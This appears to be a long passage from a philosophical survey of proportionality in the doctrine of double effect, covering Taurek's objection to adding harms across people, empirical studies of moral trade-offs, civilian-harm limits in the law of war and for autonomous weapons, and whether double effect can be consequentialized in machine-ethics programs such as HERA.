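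Harsanyi also argues that enough ordinal comparisons between people can be used to construct a cardinal scale for each person. For example, if one of Ben's gains is larger than Ann's first loss and smaller than her second, then her second loss must be larger than her first. This suggests that the ordinal tests assume more than they seem to, since they avoid amounts only because their lists of effects are short. The short list is also why the pairing rule could not determine whether a child's life outweighs five bruises.

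The Pareto principle is the only test that none of the changes in the table affect, because it uses only the signs of the effects. This holds only if each effect is assigned to one person. "The factory closes" may be bad for the owner and good for the neighbours, so a modeller who gives it a single sign has already weighed their interests against each other.

As a proportionality test, the principle permits far too much, and a cleverer rule that avoids comparing people may not do much better. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking can work for all possible preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, follow unanimous preferences and let nobody dictate. Sen later showed, as Roberts explains, that cardinal scales do not help if they are not comparable between people. A proportionality test need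 not rank every option, so neither result applies to it directly, but both suggest that a rule can decide little without comparing people.

If we can compare gains and losses between people but have no other information about utility, the rules that meet Arrow's conditions are weighted sums. If the rule must also treat everyone alike, only the unweighted sum qualifies. This is a good argument for adding up utilities, but only if we already have a common unit for measuring them, because doubling Ann's weight has the same effect on the total as doubling the numbers that measure her utility.

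### Counting lives as equal

Most programs avoid the problem by giving every life the same value. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that all human lives are perfectly equal. They call this "a strong assumption" in a footnote and say they make it to avoid judging and comparing the values of lives.

They do not seem entirely comfortable with this assumption. Later in the paper they admit that preferring the five to the man on the footbridge is questionable, and that knowing more about these people might change the preference. If all lives are equal whoever the people are, knowing more should make no difference. Yet they also criticise the Moral Machine website, which asks visitors to decide whom a driverless car should hit, for sorting the possible victims into types such as young or old and athletic or obese.

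The assumption works well when every effect is a death. It fixes the units by agreement, so the calculation in the switch case is five minus one. It does not require anyone to believe that death is as bad for a man of 90 as for a woman of 20. In Robbins's terms it is a standard of obligation, so his doubts about measurement do not apply to it.

It provides no way to weigh injury, pain or property. In the drone dilemma, for example, the modeller cannot use it to rank harm to the civilians against the safety of the ammunition factory.

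A modeller might try to extend the assumption by using choices between gambles, which Harsanyi says can reveal the sizes of gains and losses on one person's own scale. The modeller would set everyone's death at −1 and measure each other harm by the risk of death that the person would accept to avoid it. If Ann would accept a 1 in 100 risk to avoid a broken leg, and Ben only 1 in 1,000, her broken leg has a value of −0.01 and his −0.001. Breaking Ann's leg to spare five people like Ben the same injury would then fail, with a total of −0.005. But Ann may accept the larger risk because her leg matters more to her, or because she has less to live for, and the modeller cannot tell which from her choices. In the second case, her injuries would count for more only because she is unhappy with her life.

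The alternative is to give each kind of injury one number for everyone, so that nobody has to know how each person experiences it. John Rawls did something similar in his theory of justice. According to Harsanyi, Rawls first seemed to define the worst-off person by utility and later by the amount of "primary goods" that person has. But a broken finger then counts the same for a pianist as for a singer, and the modeller still has to decide how many broken fingers are as bad as a death.

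### Whether losses to different people add up

Someone could accept every comparison between two people and still object to adding up suffering across people. The philosopher John Taurek makes this objection in *Should the numbers count?* (1977), an article on whom to rescue. "Suffering is not additive in this way", he writes. In his example, however many people have a minor headache, their discomfort does not add up to anyone's migraine.

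Taurek's doubt is independent of Robbins's, though people often confuse the two. Robbins's doubt arises even with one loser and one gainer, whereas Taurek's arises only when several people are on the same side. Taurek's doubt would remain even if we could measure pain perfectly.

In Taurek's main example, which Spiegel summarises, David needs a whole dose of a drug to survive, but the same dose would save five other people. Taurek denies that the number alone is a reason to save the five. He would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, applies the same reasoning to a choice between one person and ten billion, and traces Taurek's view to a distinction between losses to people and losses of people. Taurek counts only losses to people, which do not add up because each is suffered by a different person. In his view, counting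 the loss of people would treat them like objects.

A defender of the sum can agree that nobody suffers the total. Chapman (2012), in *Counting the Numbers Fairly*, compares five people who each suffer an amount x with one person who suffers 5x. Helping the five reduces how many people suffer, while helping the one reduces how much a person suffers, and both may be worth doing. A total of −5 can therefore record five separate losses without implying that they merge into one large loss. But a sum gives both situations the same number even if they call for different responses.

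*Yes Numbers Count* (2019), a set of course notes from Pomona College, takes another reply to Taurek from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. Taurek agrees that one ought to save a single person stranded on a rock as the tide comes in. But if two people are on one rock and one is on another, he would give the two rocks equal chances. The second person on the first rock then makes no difference to the choice, even though a rescuer ought to save him if he were the only one in danger.

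Taurek also has an argument that does not depend on numbers. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, summarises it using two strangers: X may lose his life, and Y may lose an arm. If the choice were Y's, he would be permitted to save his own arm. What others ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do. So it cannot be true that others ought to save X's life. The argument would undermine more than the sum, since it denies that an outsider must give priority even to a much larger loss. Parfit asks whether some difference between Y and the outsider might block the step from what Y ought to do to what others ought to do. One obvious difference is that Y would be giving up his own arm, while the outsider would give up nothing.

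Taurek was discussing whom to help, and his view has stranger results for harms that the agent causes. Suppose a program compares people one at a time, without adding, so that each death is matched by each life saved. If equal stakes are enough, a bystander may turn a trolley away from one person and towards five, much as EachForOne let the lorry driver kill a thousand. If the good must exceed the harm, the bystander is forbidden to turn the trolley even to save a million. The pairing rule avoids both results without adding any suffering together, because it pairs lives one to one and bases the verdict on those left unpaired. A follower of Taurek can deny that the unpaired lives should affect the verdict, but must then explain why the second person on the rock makes no difference.

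## Whether people agree on how much good justifies a harm

To apply most proportionality tests, someone must decide how much one person's loss counts against another's gain. A modeller could ask people for these weights instead of inventing them. This would work well if each person answered consistently and different people gave similar answers.

### Which dilemmas people find hard

Lindner and colleagues included the Pareto principle in the HERA library partly because of a psychological study. They cite it as showing that the Pareto and utilitarian principles disagree in "exactly those cases" people rate as difficult. For that study, *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (2017), Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants compared three dilemmas in pairs and chose the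 harder one in each pair, on the understanding that they should aim to save lives.

The three dilemmas were the switch case, the overloaded boat, and a pregnancy case in which doctors can save a woman's triplets only with a treatment that kills her. The two principles disagree about the switch and pregnancy cases, but both require the crew to throw the biggest man out of the boat.

| Pair | Votes for the harder dilemma |
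|---|---|
| Pregnancy and switch | 30 and 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 and 22 |
| Switch and boat | 44 and 16 |

The last result is clear. Kuhnert and colleagues also report the second as significant at the 5% level, but an exact two-sided test gives a probability of about 5.2%, just above that threshold. Participants also rated how difficult their chosen dilemma was on a scale from 0 to 100, and these ratings did not differ significantly.

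The phrase "exactly those cases" is therefore too strong. Kuhnert and colleagues modelled a fourth dilemma, about shooting down a hijacked plane, but did not test it. The boat was the only dilemma of the supposedly easier kind, so some other feature of it could explain the votes. The participants also did not say what they would do, so the study does not show whether people agree about the hard cases.

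### Trading civilians for soldiers

A much larger study tested whether people's trade-offs are consistent. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, described a war that country A is certain to win. If A fights only the enemy army, six million soldiers will die. If A also bombs civilians, the enemy will surrender sooner. Killing four million civilians would save almost all the soldiers. A can also kill fewer, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed.

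The participants were 1,745 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk in 2016. Each judged 21 scenarios twice, choosing the outcome that felt morally right. The scenarios put two to seven million soldiers at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. In one round, the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

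Guzmán and colleagues tested whether people's answers satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a standard from economics. Someone who chooses outcome x when y is available reveals that x seems to them at least as right as y. They violate the axiom if their other choices reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that y seems more right than x. Someone who always maximises a well-behaved utility function never violates it.

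Between 71% and 78% of participants had no violations, depending on the version of the story. Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61 violations. People who always choose the same extreme cannot violate the axiom, so those who compromised are a better test. About 71% of participants chose an intermediate outcome at least once, and between 58% and 64% of this group had no violations, depending on the version.

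The psychologist Joshua Greene disputes what this implies about how people make moral judgements. His theory attributes these judgements to a contest between emotion and reasoning, and he argues that it can allow for compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) respond that he does not address their main point, that the compromises were consistent. A modeller can use consistent answers without knowing which theory is correct.

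### What the fitted weights mean

Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a utility function to the average answers:

v(c, s) = α^(1/σ) × c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × s^((σ−1)/σ)

Here c and s are the numbers of civilians spared and soldiers saved, α is the weight on civilians, and σ measures how strongly the answers respond when each civilian death saves more soldiers. The estimates of σ were all close to 2. The last column below follows from the formula and applies when c and s are equal.

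| Version | α | Soldiers' lives that balance one civilian's |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.1 |

The weight given to a civilian's life changed with consent, even though the options involved the same numbers of deaths. A program that gives every life one fixed value would not account for this change, just as a list of effects leaves out the patient's consent in the morphine case.

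The exchange rate also depends on how many people in each group survive. With σ at 2, it is twice as high when s is four times c as when the two are equal. A sum with a fixed value per life would almost always be highest at one extreme, bombing as much as possible or not at all. But in the six-million example, the fitted function is highest at about two million civilian deaths and three million soldier deaths. This total is about a million more than the heaviest bombing would cause, so most participants were not simply minimising deaths.

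These weights do not transfer directly to the proportionality condition. The bombing works by demoralising the enemy population, so the civilians' deaths are a means and not a side effect. The traditional doctrine would forbid any bombing in this story. Some participants may have given extra weight to civilians because they objected to using them this way, and the fitted α cannot separate that objection from the value they put on civilian lives.

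The participants also chose the outcome that seemed most right, whereas proportionality concerns which outcomes are permissible. Someone who thinks killing two million civilians is best might also accept killing one million or three million, so the answers do not show where that person's limit lies.

### Excessive harm in the law of war

The main official use of a proportionality condition is in the law of armed conflict. Zając (2023) reviews how autonomous weapons might comply with this condition, starting from the rule in the Red Cross's compilation of customary law. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The same standard appears in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

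Since the law separately forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, this rule governs side effects. It applies to what the commander expects before the attack, so an attack can be lawful even if it turns out to kill far more people than anyone could have foreseen. Applying it takes three steps:

1. Estimate the harm to civilians.
2. Assess the military advantage.
3. Decide whether the harm is excessive.

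The first step is largely physics, and armies already use software to predict the effects of explosions. Zając thinks commanders must also count deaths from indirect harm, such as when bombing a bridge cuts power to a hospital. The second step is harder because the advantage depends on the battle plan. Destroying a tank gives a greater advantage if the tank blocks the route of a major offensive. The third step is to compare these two assessments, which have no common unit.

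"Excessive" is a lenient standard. The military lawyer Gary Solis writes that close cases do not violate the rule, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court goes further, criminalising only "clearly excessive" harm. The threshold tests considered earlier required the good to exceed the harm by a margin, whereas in law an attack becomes illegal only when the harm exceeds the advantage by a significant amount.

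Adil Haque, a legal theorist, argues that the moral presumption is the opposite, and that soldiers should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. Suppose an objective is worth ten civilian lives, and "clearly" means by a factor of two. The lenient standard then permits attacks that would kill up to 20 civilians, while Haque's permits only those that would kill fewer than five. People who apply different standards would therefore disagree about an attack that would kill between five and 20 civilians, even if they agree on what the objective is worth.

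When lives are at stake on both sides, some philosophers suggest a rate for weighing them. Thomas Hurka holds that a nation must trade its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. Zając applies this to an American captain who, while trying to get two wounded men to safety, fired missiles at a building he knew contained a mother and child. If the men would otherwise have died, Hurka's rate permits the attack, but it would not have done so if two mothers with two children each had been inside. The rate is hard to apply to most attacks because they do not save a known number of soldiers.

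### Asking the experts

If the rule has a settled meaning in practice, people who study or apply it should give similar answers. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Unreliable Protection*. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens. Each participant read two military scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate.

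Statman and colleagues assessed the experts' reliability by whether their answers converged, responded to relevant facts, and resisted bias. The academics and officers responded well to relevant facts, unlike the laypeople, but neither group of experts reached a reasonable level of agreement. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes the missing number as the coefficient that converts military value into permitted civilian deaths. He and his colleagues had hoped experts would help them find it, "but they couldn't".

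This study is more relevant to double effect than the one by Guzmán and colleagues, because the civilian deaths are side effects of attacks on military targets. The two studies asked different people different questions, so they do not show that the same people are individually consistent and also disagree with each other. But the two findings are compatible. Suppose one officer would accept two civilian deaths to destroy a tank and ten to destroy a bridge, while another would accept 20 and 100. Both treat the bridge as worth five tanks, and neither contradicts himself. They still disagree about whether destroying the bridge would justify 50 civilian deaths, and testing their consistency will not show who is right.

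People may also judge differently in the field than in surveys. *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of AI advisers in military decisions, cites research in which framing, time pressure and the institutional setting shifted moral judgements. An officer under fire might therefore set a different limit on acceptable harm than when answering a questionnaire.

*In Bello Proportionality* (2022) concludes from the experts' disagreement that there is serious doubt whether they can offer practical guidance. It proposes understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. This could help identify a callous or careless commander. But two conscientious commanders may still set different limits, and Ellis's question about what exactly a wise person would consider remains unanswered. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute,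 would instead have armies concentrate on procedure, checking how a commander reached the decision and investigating civilian harm afterwards.

### Price tags for autonomous weapons

The lack of a number for how much good justifies a harm is a more urgent problem for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Zając thinks that software could not judge whether harm is excessive unless it had human-level intelligence. His three proposals leave that judgement to people, but two of them still need software that can estimate civilian harm reliably.

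The most cautious proposal is to use such weapons only where they will cause no more than negligible harm to civilians. Zając thinks this would still allow almost all air combat, most naval combat and some fighting on land. The proportionality condition would then hardly be needed.

For a strike on a specific target, a commander could decide in advance how many civilian deaths would be excessive. On arrival, the weapon would estimate the harm and attack only if it was within that limit. The commander's judgement could be out of date within an hour if the target was a building at the centre of a battle, but a railway link would probably be just as important a day later. Zając argues that human pilots already work under limits of this kind, and that a machine would not be tempted to lower its estimate to let the strike go ahead.

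His most controversial proposal extends this to classes of targets. Every few days, commanders would set a "price tag" for destroying, say, any enemy tank in one sector. The weapon could then attack whenever:

expected civilian deaths ≤ price tag

This is a net utility test in which each civilian death counts as −1, and an act passes if the number of deaths is no greater than the value assigned to the tank.

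Critics doubt that a military target can be given a value in civilian lives. Marcus Wagner argues that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar installation at a particular moment is worth. Zając replies that commanders can often judge this a few hours ahead, as they must whenever they launch a weapon that takes time to arrive. Louise Doswald-Beck holds that nobody can say a factory is worth a particular number of civilians. Zając accepts that there is no exact number, but thinks reasonable people can agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is almost always excessive, while killing one usually is not.

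That reply supports the idea of limits better than it supports assigning a target an exact value. The weapon needs one number, and the agreement Zając describes is compatible with any number from 2 to 99. A cautious army could choose a number near the bottom of that range, but it would then be following Haque's standard rather than discovering the true value of a tank.

The limit on civilian deaths per tank also has to allow for targets that turn out to be worthless. Zając admits that a weapon may not recognise an abandoned tank. If a third of the tanks in a sector are abandoned and destroying one achieves nothing, a limit of three civilian deaths for a working tank should fall to two for a tank of unknown condition. A limit on each strike also does not cap the total, so with a limit of two per tank, a weapon that destroys 50 tanks could kill 100 civilians without exceeding it.

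Other writers have tried to avoid exact numbers. J.D. Wright grades both the harm and the advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. He counts substantial harm for a marginal advantage as excessive and equal grades as proportionate, although he advises restraint in counterinsurgency. His scheme resembles an ordinal test. Zając objects that it only moves the vagueness into the grades, since commanders must decide what "moderate" means. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, considered having weapons learn from examples of human judgements. Zając doubts that lawyers and ethicists could supply enough correctly decided cases, and the disagreement that Statman and colleagues found is a good reason for that doubt.

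Treating the rule as a comparison of utilities still has some merit. Commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of their own plans and to value their troops' lives above those of enemy civilians. With a number set in advance, reviewers can notice these biases and hold similar attacks to the same limit. Zając compares price tags to the formulas that hospitals use in emergencies, which few people would want to replace with each doctor's intuition. The comparison is fair with regard to consistency, but hospitals use their formulas mostly to decide whom to help first, while a price tag sets how many people an army may kill.

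### What agreement would settle

A modeller faced with disagreement could take an average, as Cook proposes for moral thresholds, but would have to choose which average to use and whose answers to include. Suppose five reviewers would accept at most 2, 5, 8, 20 and 60 civilian deaths for the same objective. The mean is 19 and the median is 8, so an attack expected to kill 15 civilians would be permissible by the mean but not by the median. Without the most permissive reviewer, the mean falls below 9 and the attack fails by both measures. The modeller could instead permit only what all five accept, forbid what all five reject, and return "undetermined" for the rest. Every attack expected to kill between 3 and 60 civilians would then be undetermined.

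Even complete agreement would not show that the number was right. If every commander in an army valued an enemy civilian at a tenth of one of his own soldiers, their agreement would reflect a shared prejudice. Disagreement does not show that there is no right answer either, since some of the experts may be mistaken.

Agreement would still be useful, because two commanders with the same information would reach the same verdict and an outsider could check whether they had followed the rule. The legal scholar Marco Sassòli, whom Zając quotes, suggests that one advantage of autonomous weapons may be that they oblige states to agree on how to calculate proportionality. States could then hold one another to the agreed figure, and critics who thought it too high would know which number to challenge.

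## Whether double effect stays distinct from consequentialism

A commander who decides how many lives destroying a tank is worth is trading lives for military gains at a fixed rate, much as a utilitarian would. This raises the suspicion that a proportionality condition turns double effect into consequentialism with a few extra rules. Stephen Kershnar and Robert Kelly, two critics whom Moschella answers, leave a full proportionality condition out of their statement of the doctrine. They write that "the problem is to fill that condition without it becoming an optimality condition", which would require the best outcome available.

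Defenders can point to three differences from utilitarianism:

1. Two acts can have equally good outcomes and still get different verdicts.
2. An agent may perform an act even though a better one is available.
3. Some gains cannot justify some harms, however many people gain.

A theory could have any one of these features without the others, so each needs its own test.

### Four cases

In each case below, the agent can act or do nothing. A life saved counts as +1, a death as −1 and a headache prevented as +0.00001, so a million headaches are worth ten lives. The total is the gain over doing nothing. The ratio test requires the good to be more than twice the harm, and the lexical test ranks lives above headaches. All three versions of double effect include the traditional absolute ban on harm as a means.

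| Case | Total | Utilitarianism | Double effect with a plain sum | Double effect with a ratio of 2 | Double effect with a lexical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One dies as a side effect and five live | +4 | Required | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| (b) One dies as a means and five live | +4 | Required | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| (c) One dies as a side effect and a million people are spared a headache | +9 | Required | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
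| (d) 100 die as a side effect and 101 live | +1 | Required | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

Cases (a) and (b) have the same total, yet all three versions of double effect permit (a) and forbid (b). As with the switch and the footbridge, the verdicts differ only because of the means condition. Without it, all three versions would permit (b). Double effect can therefore give different verdicts on acts with equally good outcomes, even if its proportionality condition is a plain sum.

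The ban on killing someone to spare headaches depends entirely on the choice of proportionality test. Under the plain sum, just over 100,000 headaches are enough to justify a death. The ratio only raises this to just over 200,000. The lexical test forbids the act at any number, and so does the pairing rule, since nobody can match a death with a headache. In case (d), by contrast, the ratio forbids the act and the lexical test permits it. Someone who objects to both (c) and (d) could combine the tests by requiring a ratio at the level of lives.

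To show that double effect can permit an agent to do less than the best, we need a case with a third option. If the agent in (a) could instead save seven people, again killing one as a side effect, utilitarianism would require saving the seven. All three versions of double effect would permit either rescue, even with a necessity clause, because both cause the same harm.

Some consequentialists, called satisficers, also permit less than the best and accept any outcome that is good enough. A consequentialist can also refuse to trade lives for headaches by ranking any outcome with fewer deaths above any with more. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about the program by Dennis and others that ranks plans by their worst violation. They grant that it has a deontological flavour, but think it appears consequentialist because it evaluates plans by their ultimate consequences. The different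 verdicts on (a) and (b) are harder for a consequentialist to reproduce.

### A weaker form of utilitarianism

Lindner and colleagues call their proportionality clause, which requires only a positive total, a weaker form of utilitarianism. But some plans that utilitarianism permits fail the clause as they define it, so it is not weaker in the logical sense.

Suppose seven people are in the water and the only lifeboat holds two. Counting +1 for each survivor and −1 for each death, launching the boat totals 2 − 5 = −3, and doing nothing totals −7. Their utilitarian principle permits only the launch, but the launch fails the proportionality clause because its total is negative. If the clause measured the gain over doing nothing, the launch would pass with a gain of 4. The description would then be accurate, since the best plan has a positive gain whenever it is better than doing nothing.

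Even with that repair, the description fits only one of the five clauses. Once a plan has satisfied the other four, though, only the total matters, so the program judges side effects as a satisficing utilitarian would. This is why it would permit the killing in case (c).

Lindner and colleagues use "consequentialist" broadly enough to cover principles against causing harm, and their means clause implements a variant of such a principle. The means clause is not consequentialist on the usual definition, under which only the goodness of the outcome matters, because two plans can end in equally good states while only one of them depends on a harm.

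### Building the means condition into the outcome

A consequentialist can reply that the outcomes of (a) and (b) are not equally good, because the outcome of (b) includes a man having been used to save others, which is bad. James Dreier set out the general strategy in 1993, in a passage quoted in Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011). This strategy takes the features of an act that a theory treats as relevant and "build[s] them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, the broken promise gets a negative weight with lexical priority over everything else.

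To consequentialize a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that an agent who always chooses a top-ranked outcome will follow the theory. Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that this works for any plausible theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a simple way to do it, which is to rank the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every available act it forbids.

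A modeller could count using a person as a bad outcome in the Freiburg planning language by adding a lasting fact, "the man has been used", with a utility of −10. The push from the footbridge would then have a total utility of −1 + 5 − 10 = −6 and fail the proportionality clause. The program would still forbid the push if the modeller deleted the means clause and the −1 for pushing.

If the trolley threatened twelve people, however, the total would be −1 + 12 − 10 = 1, and the program would permit the push. To reproduce the traditional ban, the modeller needs a penalty that no benefit can outweigh. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the same approach to a ban on lying, in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. The penalty also depends on whether a man has been used as a means, so either the program still runs the means check or the modeller does it himself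 and enters the answer.

People consequentialize theories for different reasons. Portmore finds the basic idea of consequentialism compelling and wants a version without utilitarianism's unpleasant verdicts. Dreier wants to show that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is as unimportant as the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar does it for convenience, because a theory that ranks outcomes can use the tools of decision theory when an agent is uncertain what will happen. Lazar's reason is a good one for a programmer and doesn't commit anyone to consequentialism.

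### Limits on what a ranking can reproduce

Brown argues that the strategy cannot work for every theory. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible outcomes, and that an act is right if and only if no available outcome ranks above its own. He then proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** any two agents who face the same possible outcomes may choose the same ones.
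- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one available option is always permissible.
- **Dominance:** if x is permissible and y is not in one situation, then y is never permissible in any situation where x is available.

The means condition is not agent-neutral. Suppose two strangers are each about to use a different man as a means by pushing him off a bridge, and Ann can stop them only by using a third man in the same way. Double effect forbids her to push him. But if using a man is simply a bad outcome, she ought to push him, because two uses are worse than one.

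The consequentializer can answer that Ann should rank her own pushing below other people's. Each stranger would then have a different ranking, with his own push near the bottom. Brown considers whether they might still share one goal, as two runners share the goal of winning although only one can win. He replies that a shared ranking would have to compare Ann's outcomes with a stranger's. Because nobody chooses between those, many rankings fit the verdicts equally well, and none can be singled out as *the* good.

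This reply depends on requiring exactly one ranking, which Portmore could reject. He holds that agents have a special responsibility for their own acts, which gives Ann a reason to prefer that she not be the one who pushes. But his view is then very different from the idea that everyone should bring about the best outcome, and whether to call it consequentialism is partly a question of terminology. Either way, no single ranking shared by Ann and the strangers gives the verdicts of double effect.

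The version of double effect by Bonnemains and colleagues also violates the condition against dilemmas, because it forbids both pushing the man and doing nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier considers theories with such dilemmas implausible. Others suggest a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option has another above it. This requires at least three options, because two options cannot each outrank the other, and the bystander on the footbridge has only two.

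Permission to do less than the best can break dominance. In Brown's example, an outcome is permissible if it contains at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative:

| Situation | Well-being in the available outcomes | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120, 100, 80 | 120 and 100 |
| 2 | 100, 80, 60 | 100 and 80 |

The outcome with 80 is wrong in the first situation and permissible in the second, although the outcome with 100 is available in both, and no fixed ranking can produce this pattern.

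A plain sum measured against doing nothing can also permit an agent to do less than the best. Suppose one act leaves one person dead and another leaves three dead. If doing nothing would leave two dead, only the first act has a positive total, but if it would leave five dead, both do, so a rule that requires only a positive total permits the deadlier act as well. Permission to do less than the best therefore distinguishes double effect from consequentialism on Brown's definition, although many satisficers would object to a definition that excludes them.

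The headache verdict creates no such difficulty, because a rule of always choosing the lexically best outcome meets all three conditions. A lexical test therefore supports the headache verdict where a plain sum does not, but a consequentialist could easily adopt the same verdict.

### What a theory counts as relevant

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, agree that there are limits, unless one allows "unilluminating" redescriptions of the options. In an example they take from Sen, a polite guest may take the medium slice of cake when a bigger one is on offer, but not when the medium slice is the biggest left. No ranking of slices gives both verdicts. A ranking can give both if "the medium slice beside a bigger one" and "the medium slice as the biggest" count as different options. But if every option can occur in only one situation, a ranking can reproduce any set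 of verdicts, so finding one reveals nothing about the theory.

Dietrich and List represent a theory by specifying which properties matter in each context and which sets of properties outweigh which others. Two theories can agree on every verdict and still differ in these respects. Dietrich and List compare such theories to scientific theories that predict the same observations but explain them differently.

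The original Freiburg model rules out the push because pushing is bad in itself and the man's death is a means. The revised model, with its −10, rules it out only because the good does not outweigh the bad. Someone could therefore dispute the revised model's verdict by arguing for a number closer to zero, without having to argue about whether it is wrong to use people, as they would with the original.

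Another question is whether an act's badness can explain its wrongness. Twentieth-century critics such as W. D. Ross thought that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong, so its badness cannot explain its wrongness. The −10 also seems unable to explain why using the man is wrong, since the modeller chose it to get the verdict he already accepted. Consequentializers who take their theory seriously reply that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring outcomes, and that a duty to respect the man can be a reason for Ann to prefer not to use him.

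That reply makes the view coherent, but it doesn't give consequentialism any special claim to double effect. The same move works in other directions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone could turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by assuming that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure, but few people would conclude that utilitarians are therefore Kantians. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues further that even standard Kantian ethics cannot be turned into a substantive version of consequentialism.

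### When the weight depends on the means

Quinn's two standards, a lower one for side effects and a higher one for harm through direct agency, look easier to consequentialize than an absolute ban, because they already involve weighing. Suppose a harm through direct agency counts 50 times. The modeller still has to decide whose direct agency gets the extra weight, and Ann's choice shows why this matters:

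| Whose direct agency counts 50 times | Good from stopping the strangers | Harm from Ann's push | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 100 | 50 | Ann may push |
| Only Ann's own | 2 | 50 | Ann may not push |

If the weight applies to everyone, it describes how bad each event is, and a single ranking of outcomes can include it. If it applies only to the agent who is choosing, the ranking varies by agent and is no longer agent-neutral. Both versions forbid pushing one man off a footbridge to save five from a trolley, so testing only that case would not distinguish them.

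In Dietrich and List's terms, the versions differ on which property matters: how much people are used overall, or whether this agent uses this person. Quinn objects to presuming that a victim is available for one's purposes. His objection fits the second property better, because Ann would be presuming this about the third man even if she stopped two strangers from presuming it about others.

### If intention does not affect permissibility

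Double effect faces the opposite threat if its other conditions cannot be defended, because proportionality alone must then separate permissible acts from impermissible ones. According to Moschella, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that the doctrine's appeal is "illusory" and that an agent's intention cannot in itself determine whether an act is permissible.

Two pilots could fly the same bombing raid and kill the same people for different reasons. The bombs would destroy a munitions factory and kill civilians, and the deaths would break the enemy's morale. One pilot wants to destroy the factory, and the other wants to break morale. The Freiburg means clause tests whether a harm is a means to one of the agent's goals. The deaths are a side effect for the first pilot but a means for the second, so the program would permit the first pilot's raid, if it was proportionate, and forbid the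 second's. A general deciding whether to order the raid would probably think it strange for the decision to depend on which pilot was flying.

Uwe Steinhoff, another critic whom Moschella answers, thinks the usual comparison between two bombers is misleading because the bombers differ in more than intention. When he holds everything else constant, he sees no intuitive difference in permissibility.

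Moschella replies that what people choose shapes their characters in a way that what they merely accept does not. A critic can agree, and think worse of the second pilot, without concluding that the raid is permissible for one and forbidden for the other. Another of Moschella's arguments bears more directly on permissibility. Every choice damages some good as a side effect, if only by neglecting it, so no one could obey an absolute ban on all harm. It follows that an absolute ban can cover only some harms, but not that intention must determine which ones.

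A programmer who agreed with Scanlon could use a causal limit instead, leaving out of the sum any good that comes about through harm to someone else. Both pilots would then have to justify the raid by the factory alone, and would get the same verdict. In case (b), the five survive through the man's death, so the total is −1. In case (a) it is still 4. The program would therefore distinguish equally good outcomes regardless of anyone's intentions. The words "to someone else" are necessary because a surgeon who amputates a leg also does good through harm.

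### If means and side effects cannot be told apart

The causal rule still requires a way to separate a harm from whatever produces the good, and philosophers call the difficulty of doing this the problem of closeness. The traditional doctrine permits removing a pregnant woman's cancerous womb but forbids an abortion to save her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to see why the death of the fetus would be a side effect in the first case but part of the means in the second, and that no clear resolution has emerged.

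Moschella counts as intended only what the agent's plan requires, so she treats the death of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade as a side effect. The philosopher Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended the harm. On Moschella's account, the death would be a side effect of the shove too, and the shove would have to be wrong for some other reason.

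Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. They might say that a driver who swerves a trolley to spare a wildflower intends to kill the workman he hits, but that a bystander who diverts one to save five people only foresees the one death. In that case, their judgement about proportionality determines what they call a means. Modellers could build the same bias into a program when they decide whether to represent a man's death and his position on the track as one fact or two.

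If the death in case (b) counts as a side effect, the proportionality tests cannot distinguish (b) from (a). The plain sum, the ratio of 2 and the lexical test all permit the push. A ratio of 5 or more would forbid it, but would also forbid turning the switch. How much double effect then differs from consequentialism depends on the test. With a plain sum measured against doing nothing, it differs from utilitarianism mainly in permitting acts that are not the best available. With a lexical test, it also does not let a million headaches outweigh the life of the person living near the factory, but neither do some forms of consequentialism.

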